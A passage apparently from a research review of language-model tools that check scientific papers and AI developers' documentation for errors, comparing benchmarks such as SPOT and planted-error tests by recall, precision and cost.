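Neither of the two early projects seems to have become a routine checking service. In July 2025 Gitonga was already describing YesNoError as a provider of "alpha-detection" tools, alpha being an investor's term for returns above the market. In May 2026 the tracking site Earlybird showed five recent posts from the company's X account. All five summarised new research, mostly on AI, and none reported an error. The Black Spatula Project's website still suggested o1 and Claude 3.5 to volunteers in May 2026, long after better models had appeared, so work on the project had probably slowed or stopped. It did have some influence on research, as one of its members had pointed Zhang and Abernethy to the collection of withdrawn papers they used for their test.

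### A language model as the reader for statcheck

In the Leiden thesis on statcheck and GRIM, Pleunes gave the language model a much narrower task. It only extracts the test results from an article, whatever their format. The check is still statcheck's comparison of the printed p-value with a recomputed one.

Pleunes's script recognises most of the test results that statcheck misses. In its developers' validation study, statcheck recognised 61.2% of the test results. Pleunes's script recognised 98.4%, but only in a subset of articles whose web versions contained all the results, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. The script's accuracy was 97% to 99%, about the same as statcheck's, but high accuracy is easy for either tool to reach when most results are consistent.

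The effect on recall could still be large. A program that checked results as accurately as statcheck but read 98.4% of them would catch about 84% of all inconsistencies, compared with an estimated 52% for statcheck.

The GRIM script did much worse, partly because the model often failed to identify whether the test applied to a given average. A checker for system cards would have a similar problem identifying which scores are comparable.

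### Tests on papers with known errors

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 known errors. They drew on PubPeer and on WithdrarXiv, a dataset of papers withdrawn by their authors from the preprint server arXiv. They kept an error only if the authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. Faulty equations and proofs accounted for 37 errors and duplicated images for 27. Another 18 were mismatched values between text, tables and figures, the kind of error that a screen of system cards would mainly look for.

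The researchers gave ten models the text and images of each paper and asked for a list of all errors with their locations. A flag counted as correct only if its location matched a known error and another model, GPT-4.1, confirmed that both descriptions referred to the same mistake. OpenAI's o3 had the best results, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. In four attempts, it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

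When run eight times on the same papers, the models rarely found the same errors again. A single run of o3 found 18.4% of the errors on average, while four runs together found 37.8%. Each additional run can also add false alarms for someone to check.

Zhang and Abernethy ran a larger test on papers from WithdrarXiv. They selected 1,225 papers whose authors had named the error when withdrawing them, and tested five models on a random sample of 245. Each model could report up to five critical problems per paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 served as judges. A paper counted as a hit if both judges agreed that the tested model had reported exactly the problem the authors named. To estimate precision, the judges also decided whether each reported problem was real, even if the authors had not mentioned it.

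The table compares three models that took part in both tests. The figures for withdrawn papers are for PDF files, at June 2025 prices.

| Model | SPOT recall | SPOT precision | Withdrawn papers: hit rate | Withdrawn papers: precision | Withdrawn papers: cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 48.2% | 29.5% | $0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 39.2% | 35.2% | $0.16 |
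| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning mode) | 6.0% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 36.4% | $0.16 |

Claude's low hit rate was partly due to the file format. It reported no problems in 64.9% of the PDFs, but its hit rate rose to 24.1% when it received the papers' LaTeX source (the text that authors typeset to produce a paper). The other models' hit rates changed much less.

The precision figures for withdrawn papers are less certain than the hit rates, because no human expert checked the flags and the judges often disagreed. Gemini accepted 55.0% of o3's flags as real problems, while o3 accepted only 36.9% of its own. Gemini was also more lenient in judging hits. In one case, it accepted a match because it judged an unnumbered equation in the checker's report "extremely likely" to be equation 13, which the authors had named.

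These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that recall on planted errors rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% in July 2026. The two tests still help show how scoring rules affect precision.

### GPT-5 reads 2,500 AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) applied a newer model to papers from AI research, the field that also produces system cards. It randomly sampled papers from two AI conferences, ICLR (1,600 papers from 2018 to 2025) and NeurIPS (500 from 2021 to 2025), and from the journal TMLR (400 from 2022 to 2025).

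Their checker first has GPT-5 read the paper and list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between claims and results. Its instructions exclude matters of judgement such as novelty and experimental design. GPT-5 then goes through the list again, removes apparent false alarms and marks mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sorts the remaining items by type, and GPT-5 suggests corrections. Checking a paper cost less than $0.50.

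The checker flagged 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%) and raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper. YesNoError had flagged 3.3% of its papers. The collections differ, but such a wide gap must also reflect how readily each system raises a flag, so the share of papers flagged is a poor measure of how many contain errors.

Of the flags, 54.0% concerned mathematics and formulas, 31.4% the text, 9.3% tables and figures, and 5.3% cross-references. Some of the flagged mistakes were serious. In one ICLR paper from 2020, a faulty step in a proof invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Others were small inconsistencies of the kind a system card might contain. For example, one paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

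The checker also flagged claims that conflicted with facts outside the paper. One paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs, when the real number was about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training. Knowledge from training will be less useful for checking a new system card, because the test results in it are usually new too.

The average number of flags rose over time, for example from 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could have caused this, so Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS analysis with only the first ten pages of each paper and still found an increase. But they report precision only for all years together, so more false alarms in recent papers could account for part of the rise.

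### How Bianchi and colleagues measured precision and recall

To measure precision, the researchers randomly sampled 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags in these papers as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. The statistical uncertainty runs from about 79% to 87% if the flags are treated as independent, but the true range is wider because flags in the same paper tend to be right or wrong for similar reasons.

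The study's own authors reviewed the flags. They were qualified to judge AI papers, but they had built the checker and knew it had flagged every item they reviewed. Using outside reviewers, or mixing the flags with correct statements, would have made the test stronger.

The sample was also not typical. All 60 papers came from the roughly 27% of the 2,500 that had a flag for a potentially substantive mistake. The study does not measure precision on the rest. If those papers contain fewer real errors, precision across the whole collection would be lower than in the sample, because a screen's precision falls when errors are rarer.

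The average of 4.66 per paper is therefore a count of flags, though Bianchi and colleagues describe it as a count of mistakes. If 83.2% of all flags were correct, the checker found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper.

To measure recall, the researchers planted errors in five papers by members of the team. They put six errors into each of three copies of every paper, 90 in all, and ran the checker three times on each copy. It found 60.0% of the errors on average. Recall was 66.7% for mathematics, 61.9% for tables and figures, 55.9% for text and 53.8% for cross-references, but with so few errors in each category, these differences may be due to chance. If the overall recall also applied to natural errors, the 3.9 mistakes detected per paper would imply about 6.5 in total, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

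Many of the false alarms came from misreading the papers. The software that converted page images to text dropped a square root sign from one formula, and the checker reported the formula as wrong. In another paper, the checker misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. It also flagged a symbol that was clearly defined but usually means something else. Bianchi and colleagues found conversion errors fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanations, so a person can dismiss them faster. In a system card, table columns could similarly shift during conversion, putting a score under the wrong model.

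The checker also suggested corrections, but the study is inconsistent about how often they were right. According to the abstract, the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes. According to the body of the paper, it proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of these fixes were right. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes, but 65.4% of the confirmed mistakes. A check of the abstract against the body should catch this if it compares what the percentages refer to as well as the numbers.

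### Why precision ranges from 6% to 83%

Precision was 6.1% for o3 in SPOT and 83.2% for the GPT-5 checker. The checker uses a newer model and a second pass that removes false alarms, but much of the gap comes from how the two studies scored flags. Son and colleagues counted a flag as correct only if it matched one of the 91 errors on their list. Bianchi and colleagues checked whether each flag was a real mistake.

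SPOT counts only listed errors as correct, which keeps the highest possible precision low. The models were told to report every error, but 76 of the 83 papers had only one on the list, so a second real mistake in any of those papers counted as a false alarm. With a recall of 21.1%, o3 found about 19 of the 91 listed errors per run, and its precision of 6.1% implies a little over 300 flags. Even if those flags had included all 91 listed errors, precision would have been only about 29%.

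The same rule would lower GPT-5's measured precision. At SPOT's rate of about 1.1 listed errors per paper, 60 papers would have 66 listed errors. If the checker found 60% of those, about 40 of its 316 flags would count as correct, and its precision would be roughly 13% instead of 83% for the same output.

Son and colleagues defend their rule by arguing from case studies with experts that the models were highly unlikely to have found real errors outside the list. The test on withdrawn papers gives some reason to doubt this. In that test, o3 raised about 1,180 flags and found the error the authors had stated in 118 papers, so its precision under SPOT's rule would have been about 10%. Both judges accepted 350 of its flags as real problems, which raises precision to about 30%. Roughly two-thirds of the accepted flags were therefore problems the authors had not mentioned. Only language models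 confirmed these problems, so the true number may be lower.

SPOT contains only errors that led to a correction or retraction, while most of the mistakes that GPT-5 found were minor. The human reviewers classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, so 27% of the 316 flags identified a substantive mistake. The checker's own labels would help to narrow the list, though the reviewers agreed with 62 of the 76 confirmed mistakes it labelled substantive.

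## 2025 and 2026: error checkers tested on planted errors

SPOT used mistakes that people had already found in published papers. Researchers can also plant mistakes by changing a number, a formula or a sentence in a finished paper before they give it to a checker. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors this way in 2025, and several groups have since run larger tests.

Planted errors measure only recall. To measure false alarms, researchers run the checker on a clean copy, meaning the paper without planted errors. Some flags on that copy may identify the authors' own mistakes, so someone who understands the paper must judge each one. Most of the tests described here left this step out.

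### How the choice of errors affects recall

GPT-5 found 60% of the errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted, but only 39.1% in a test that Xi, Rao and colleagues describe in *FLAWS* (2025). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages of machine learning papers to undermine a central claim. Each model then tried to find the errors it had written, and the researchers discarded those it found. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 wrote passed this and the other filters. The final test has 713 altered papers with one error each, and models could return up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested, but its recall fell to 9.0% when only its first passage counted.

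These scores are low partly because the filter removed the easy errors. Poor scoring does not explain them, since human annotators agreed with the automatic scoring in 246 of 253 cases on whether a model had found the error. The annotators also accepted at least 90% of a sample of the planted errors as real.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics, after removing edits that looked like mere typing errors. The best combination was GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, a program that has the model check each passage against the passages around it and a running summary of the paper. It found 71.6% of the errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt.

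OpenAIReview did worst on small changes to formulas and numbers, finding 47.3% of them, compared with 85.2% of the errors in experimental design and analysis. Some of those small changes may not have been errors. When Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors, and the doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and altered empirical claims.

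### A test with 357 errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues report the most detailed of these tests in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They took 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine learning preprints from one day in July, none longer than 20 pages, and made three altered copies of each. A language model proposed each edit, and a program accepted it only if the file still compiled. Each copy contains four errors: one in a citation, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a conflict between methods and results. Each type of error is subtle in one of a paper's copies, clear in another and blatant in the third. The total falls short of 360 errors because one paper had too few equations for its three mathematical ones.

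Many of the numerical errors are internal inconsistencies of the kind a system card might contain. In a subtle example, a range ends at 0.35 in the abstract and 0.34 in the body. In a clear one, the number of galaxies is 290,000 in the abstract and 29,000 in the body. In a blatant one, a sentence divides a whole into parts of 40% and 75%.

Zubeldia and colleagues compared twelve systems. Six were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each model given a short prompt and a long one. The short prompt is a one-sentence request for a referee report, while the long one has 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. Two more ran Opus 4.7 with the same prompts in Claude Code, an agent that can run programs. The researchers also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software for arithmetic and algebra.

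The other three were publicly available reviewers. Two, both small models trained to review papers, found less than 3% of the errors. The third, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, found 40.7% in astrophysics, the only field in which it was tested. The table shows the results for the other nine systems. "False flags" is the share of flags on clean copies that the adjudicators judged clearly false.

| System | Astrophysics: all errors found | Astrophysics: numerical errors found | Astrophysics: false flags | Machine learning: all errors found | Machine learning: numerical errors found | Machine learning: false flags |
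|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 80.0% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 91.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 79.5% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 80.0% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 80.0% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 91.1% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 42.2% | 7.4% | 34.4% | 42.2% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 79.1% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 84.4% | 11.5% |
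| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 55.8% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 55.6% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 57.8% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 57.8% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 13.3% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 4.4% | 3.5% |

The highest totals were 70.6% in astrophysics, for Skepthical, and 81.1% in machine learning, for GPT-5.5 with the long prompt, each give or take five or six percentage points. Skepthical's lead in astrophysics is statistically significant, but GPT-5.5's lead over it in machine learning is not.

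These totals include errors that a check for internal inconsistencies would not look for. Citation errors were the hardest to find, because a checker often needs the cited paper to notice them, and no system found more than 46.7% of them in astrophysics. Excluding citation errors raises Skepthical's recall in astrophysics from 70.6% to 78.8%, and GPT-5.5's in machine learning from 81.1% to 88.9%. Subtle errors were harder to find than blatant ones, but the strongest systems still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

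### The effects of prompts and code

Claude Code with the short prompt found 42.2% of the numerical errors in both fields. With the long prompt, and the same model and tools, it found 91.1% in astrophysics and 86.7% in machine learning. Logs of the astrophysics runs show that the agent read the PDF and replied without running any code when given the short prompt, but wrote and ran 21 Python scripts when given the long one, which helps explain the difference.

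Running Opus 4.7 with the long prompt both inside and outside Claude Code gives an estimate of the tools' effect. In astrophysics, the tools raised recall from 79.1% to 91.1% for numerical errors and from 55.0% to 71.4% for mathematical ones. In machine learning, they made no significant difference, perhaps because those papers have fewer statements that a script can check. The gain in astrophysics may not be due to code alone, since the agent could also reread the paper several times.

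Much shorter instructions can achieve most of the same gain in recall, but with more false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues tried a 471-word prompt that names the four kinds of error and gives brief examples. With it, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of all errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, including 95.6% of the numerical errors in machine learning, the highest figure in the study. However, the share of false flags in astrophysics rose to between 17% and 27% for the three models, mostly because of wrong flags about mathematics.

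Skepthical has a separate procedure for numbers:

1. Two models from different companies each list numerical statements worth checking and quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper for each one.
2. A program keeps only the statements on which both models agree.
3. A third model sees the quotation but not the extracted number, and reads the number again. If its reading differs, the program drops the statement.
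4. Fixed Python functions carry out one of eleven checks, such as whether a table row adds up to its printed total or whether the abstract and the body give the same figure.
5. Another model reads the whole paper for conflicts that the earlier steps missed, again with a quotation for each.

The first four steps divide the work between models and code, as Pleunes did for statcheck, and they also miss anything that isn't extracted. Skepthical's reviews reported 36 of the 45 numerical errors in astrophysics, and these steps identified 27 of those 36. Most of the errors they missed were in statements that the models had not selected.

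### False alarms on clean copies

The false discovery rate, which Zubeldia and colleagues call the false-positive rate, was below 10% for most systems. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the clean astrophysics papers, of which three were clearly false, and 99 on the machine learning papers, of which four were clearly false. By comparison, about 17% of the flags that Bianchi and colleagues reviewed were wrong.

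The scoring rules made low false discovery rates easier to reach. GPT-4.1 first extracted the definite claims of error from each review, so tentative remarks did not count as flags. The adjudicators could also call a flag ambiguous, which kept it in the denominator without counting it as false. At a false discovery rate of 4%, fewer than 96% of the flags may therefore have been real errors.

The adjudicators were models and programs, not people. Three models voted on each general flag. For each citation flag, two models read the cited paper and a third broke ties. Python code checked the numerical flags by redoing the calculations. The three models often disagreed about general flags, with pairwise correlations of only 0.32 to 0.58. They agreed much more, at 0.90 or above, on whether a review had found a planted error, because they had an answer key for that task.

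For a single paper, one of the researchers checked by hand which planted errors the reviews had caught, without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with the models on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published recall may be slightly too high. Nobody checked the verdicts on false alarms by hand.

Half of all false alarms concerned mathematics. Across the stronger systems, the adjudicators judged 30% of mathematics flags false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but only 3% of general flags. The mathematics figures are less reliable than they look because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge those flags. The module identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical's reviews reported in astrophysics, so it may have rejected valid flags from other systems.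 It could also favour Skepthical by confirming flags it had raised itself.

### Omissions and pooled results

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested eleven systems, two of them commercial. The errors ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified generalisations. GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting found the most errors (71), and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest (30).

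The models found almost all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. All seven errors that no system found were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without these statements, readers cannot rule out that the authors chose the results that looked best, but no system flagged the omission. Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so the recall for deletions is unknown.

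Litvak relates this weakness to AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited text. A checker that sees only the edited text has to know what the document should contain, so a list of required contents would be better for finding omissions.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Assuming one comment per planted error, at most about 71 of these match planted errors. Nobody checked the other 441, so its precision could be anywhere from about 14% to nearly 100%. The systems that caught the most planted errors generally made the most comments, and part of their advantage may come from commenting more readily.

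Users' reactions to a public version of OpenAIReview give a little more evidence about precision. This version ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and showed 27,587 comments, of which users liked 407 and disliked 283. Nguyen and colleagues used a model to sort the disliked comments by likely reason. It classed 38.5% as false alarms and 17.3% as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures cannot establish a false discovery rate, but they suggest that some correct flags are too minor to be worth a reader's time.

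Different models often miss different errors, so pooling their results raises recall. In OpenAIReview, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran together found 83.3% of the errors, while the best single model found 71.6%. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and the commercial tools added two more. Running the same model three times found no additional errors in Litvak's test, although in SPOT, four runs of o3 had found twice as many errors as a single run.

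Zubeldia and colleagues found that, in astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt detected numerical errors almost independently of each other, with a correlation of about 0.04. Separately, they found 80.0% and 91.1% of the numerical errors. At that correlation, the two together would find about 98%.

Pooling systems also creates more comments to check. Together, Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, about seven times as many as the best system alone, and found 22 more planted errors. Merging duplicates would shorten the list, but someone would still have to check the comments that only one system made.

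Running the models is cheap by comparison. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about $0.30 per paper. The cheapest model, Gemini 3 Flash, cost $0.004 and found 36 errors, while the commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 and found 57. Zubeldia and colleagues spent an average of $0.55 per paper on a single model call with the long prompt and $2.41 on Skepthical, which took about 24 minutes.

### Long documents and charts

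The tests above used papers of ordinary length. To save money, Zubeldia and colleagues set a 20-page limit, which excludes anything as long as a large system card. The closest test on long documents is in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, by Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026). Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 documents, mostly financial and economic reports, and spent about two hours on each, including review. In one document, a school district's enrolment table lists a total of 5,155, but its rows add up to 5,208. The median document has 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The US municipal bond disclosures average 123,000 tokens, perhaps 150 to 200 pages.

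GPT-5 had the best recall, 64%, and performance fell as documents became longer. The results for the longest documents are hard to interpret because the researchers limited the input to 105,000 tokens. According to Lovering and colleagues' 2025 preprint, this limit affected up to 83 of the 375 documents. The planted evidence was also, on average, only 30% of the way through a document, so the test contains relatively few conflicts between late passages.

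Lovering and colleagues also judged GPT-5's flags on 50 unaltered research papers and accepted 136 of 196 as real inconsistencies, a precision of 69%. Errors were probably more common in these papers than in a random sample, because half had at least one inconsistency that their authors later corrected. The study's abstract puts the best model's recall at 64%, which means it missed 36% of the inconsistencies, but also states that even the best models miss almost half.

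Other tests avoid the difficulty of long documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) draws on financial documents, many longer than 32,000 words, but plants its errors in chapters or groups of paragraphs cut from them.

Checking many documents at once can fail badly. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, gave a free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro links to altered papers and asked it to list the errors. It found 18 of 30 errors in two small batches but only 4 of 144 in a larger run, where it also reported absurd phrases, such as "telepathic squirrel", that were in none of the papers. Parekh and colleagues attribute the drop to the amount of material but acknowledge that the model may have failed to fetch the files. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the larger run used batches of eight papers, only one more than a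 batch in which the model had found 15 of 21 errors. In either case, a program can reject invented findings by checking whether the quoted words occur in the document.

There is less evidence on charts. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) contains 384 real inconsistencies from 353 AI conference papers, most commonly mismatches between a figure and the text or within a figure. One of its tasks gives a model the relevant parts of the paper and four possible descriptions of the inconsistency, which is much easier than searching a whole document for an unknown error. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) plants errors that a model can find only by comparing distant parts of a PDF, but it changes words in sentences, captions and table cells, not the charts. The inconsistencies that Lovering and colleagues planted involve only text and tables. None of these tests measures how well a model finds a wrong bar in a chart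 in a document of more than 100 pages.

### How common each kind of error is

A planted-error test measures recall for a mix of errors that its designers chose. Litvak spread the errors evenly over the categories, and Zubeldia and colleagues planted almost equal numbers of each type. Real documents probably have a different mix, which can change overall recall a great deal. For example, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 79.5% of numerical errors in astrophysics but only 18.2% of citation errors. Its overall recall would be about 73% if nine in ten real errors were numerical and the rest were in citations, but about 24% if those proportions were reversed.

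Litvak suggests estimating the real mix of errors from the checkers' own findings. If a checker catches only 10% of one type of error, each one it finds in a real paper would count as ten. This requires knowing which findings are correct, and it fails for any type that no system can find, because there are no findings to scale up. Alternatively, experts could read a random sample of papers and classify the errors.

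Natural errors may also differ from planted ones of the same type. When researchers alter a number in the abstract, it conflicts with the correct number in the body, but an author who copies a wrong result into both places creates no conflict. Nguyen and colleagues raise the further concern that language models may easily notice the kinds of errors that language models write. Their audit showed that most of the planted errors were valid, but it did not show that they resemble the errors people make.

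A checker that finds most planted errors can also have very poor precision on a document with few natural ones. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a search for conflicts in a real model specification, a document in which an AI developer sets out how its models should behave. A model that reported conflicts directly produced 221 candidates, of which 3 were real, a precision of 1.4%. The simpler methods in that test often detected the tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it.

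## 2025 and 2026: AI developers' documents read by machine in bulk

The planted-error tests used research papers and financial reports. Since late 2025, several research groups have used software to read AI developers' material in bulk, including model cards, test scores and safety policies. These projects examine whether developers cover certain topics, whether different organisations report similar scores, whether developers announce changes to their safety commitments, and whether model-written cards match their sources. None of them screens system cards for internal inconsistencies. Some of the researchers had people check the software's output, which helps show which parts of screening system cards could be automated.

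### Completeness

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the public documentation of 50 models for completeness. They first looked at documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. They then drew up a list of topics that documentation should cover, based partly on the EU AI Act, and divided 100 points among them. Jailbreak tests, for example, are worth 4 points and energy use 1.

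Their software scores each model in four steps:

1. It writes search queries for each topic and sends them to Perplexity's search service, which returns passages from system cards, blog posts and other public pages.
2. Three language models read the passages separately and label the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
3. The software keeps the label that most of the three models chose.
4. It converts the labels into points and adds them up.

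Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers stayed below 60%. Tests for deceptive behavior accounted for the most lost points, 148 of a possible 200 (4 per model).

Mamirov and colleagues report no human check of these scores. They write that they validated the software on several kinds of model, including open and closed ones, but this shows only that it runs on varied documentation. They do not report how often the three models agreed, or which label counts if all three differ. An "absent" label is ambiguous, because the developer may not have published the information or the search may have missed it. A person could have estimated the error rate by checking a random sample of a few hundred labels.

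Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) faced a similar ambiguity in *Evaluation Cards*. They checked how many of 28 fields were filled in for each of 635 benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, but their database had a detailed description of only 211 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. The median was therefore low mostly because the database did not yet describe two-thirds of the benchmarks in detail, regardless of what their creators had published.

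Completeness scores can reveal omissions, which a consistency check misses, but they do not reveal contradictions. A card that gives two different results for the same jailbreak test could still earn the full 4 points, because both results are detailed.

### 100,000 scores in one format

Reuel and colleagues also compared scores from different sources, using a common format for test results developed in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Each record lists who reported the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores with a definition of each measure, and optionally the model's individual answers. Converters translate the logs of three widely used testing programs into the format, and volunteers add results from leaderboards and papers.

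A program checks each record before it enters the database, but only for missing fields and values of the wrong type. If someone typed 19% instead of 91%, the record would pass.

Evaluation Cards contains 101,955 results for 5,816 models. To make them comparable, the software first splits records with several scores into single results and matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then places each score in a hierarchy, from a family of benchmarks down to a single measure. For example, a claim about GPT-5's score on "MATH" becomes its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

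The software flags a disagreement if scores from different organisations differ by more than 5% of the measure's range, which for accuracy means five percentage points. Only one organisation reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, so no comparison is possible for those. Where several organisations reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%) exceeded the threshold. Reuel and colleagues also report these disagreements as 7.2% of the roughly 900 combinations with more than one reporter. This percentage is much lower, presumably because most of these organisations did not report the same measure.

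A fixed threshold of five points is too strict for some comparisons and too lenient for others. On a 30-question test, two more correct answers raise the score by more than five points. Yet a system card that gave a refusal rate as 94% in the text and 91% in a table would not be flagged.

Some of the disagreements may come from errors in matching names. Reuel and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 names of each kind by hand and found that the software had correctly matched 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of measures and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent, all three names would be right for about two-thirds of results, although common names may be matched more accurately than average. A wrong match can create a disagreement by treating two different tests as one, or hide a real one by treating one test as two. For instance, Hugging Face gives Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9%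 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact gives it 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

The three accuracy percentages would fail a check like the GRIM test, because any share of 200 names must be a multiple of 0.5% and none of the three is. Reuel and colleagues may have left out names for which the software found no match, which would make the denominators smaller than 200.

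### Why scores for the same test differ

Two correct scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely if the tests were set up differently. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores differ because the testers used different programs to run the test. The database keeps both scores as valid.

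Sometimes the measurements agree and only the unit differs. Perplexity, for example, expresses how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The usual calculation divides the model's total prediction error on the text, L, by the length of the text, N:

perplexity = e^(L / N)

To calculate perplexity, some programs count a text's length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues show that the same log-likelihood gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Both figures are correct if the text has about 1.28 tokens per word, but a checker that matched figures only by the label "perplexity" would report a conflict.

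Other differences come from faults or chance. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a public collection maintained at Stanford, and compared the individual results with the official ones. On one test, a change in the order of the data had led the program to select different examples. On another, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers scored zero, while the new run produced text and scores slightly above zero. On a third, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and random variation in the models' answers could explain the rest.

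Readers usually cannot tell which explanation applies, because the settings are missing. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, most often the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They also examined 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside organisation. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside organisations' records contained an average of 16.6%.

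A disagreement between a system card and an outside source is therefore weak evidence of a mistake in the card. Comparing figures within one document avoids only some of these problems. Evaluation Cards gives GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 from three organisations, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, with the highest from Artificial Analysis. Elsewhere in the paper, Reuel and colleagues give the Artificial Analysis score as 0.994. A consistency checker would probably flag the two Artificial Analysis figures, but both could be right, because the software averages the scores when an organisation has tested a model in several setups.

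### Changes in safety commitments

The projects above mostly deal with topics and numbers. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, used a language model for the harder task of judging whether developers had openly announced changes to their safety frameworks, in which they explain how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if a model has them. Zhu collected the public versions of these frameworks from twelve developers and excluded system cards because they describe tests of a model at one point in time.

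Claude Fable 5.1 helped to code 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Each commitment received an outcome code, such as "weakened", "removed" or "added". Material changes also received a code for whether the developer had announced them fully, partially or not at all in its own account of the revision. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. In its change log, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions could become less frequent, so Zhu counts the change as partially announced.

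Zhu found that where developers had published an account of their revisions, it did not fully identify 64% of the material changes. The 64% includes the 30% of changes that the account did not mention even in general terms.

A program made 2,130 checks of the quotations in the coding sheet against the original documents. This showed that the quotations were genuine, but not that the codes were right. Zhu then reviewed the codes in two rounds.

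| Review | Rows reviewed | Outcome codes changed | Announcement codes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 244 | 4 (2%) | 56 (23%) |
| Later review of disputed rows | 249 | 43 (17%) | 125 (50%) |

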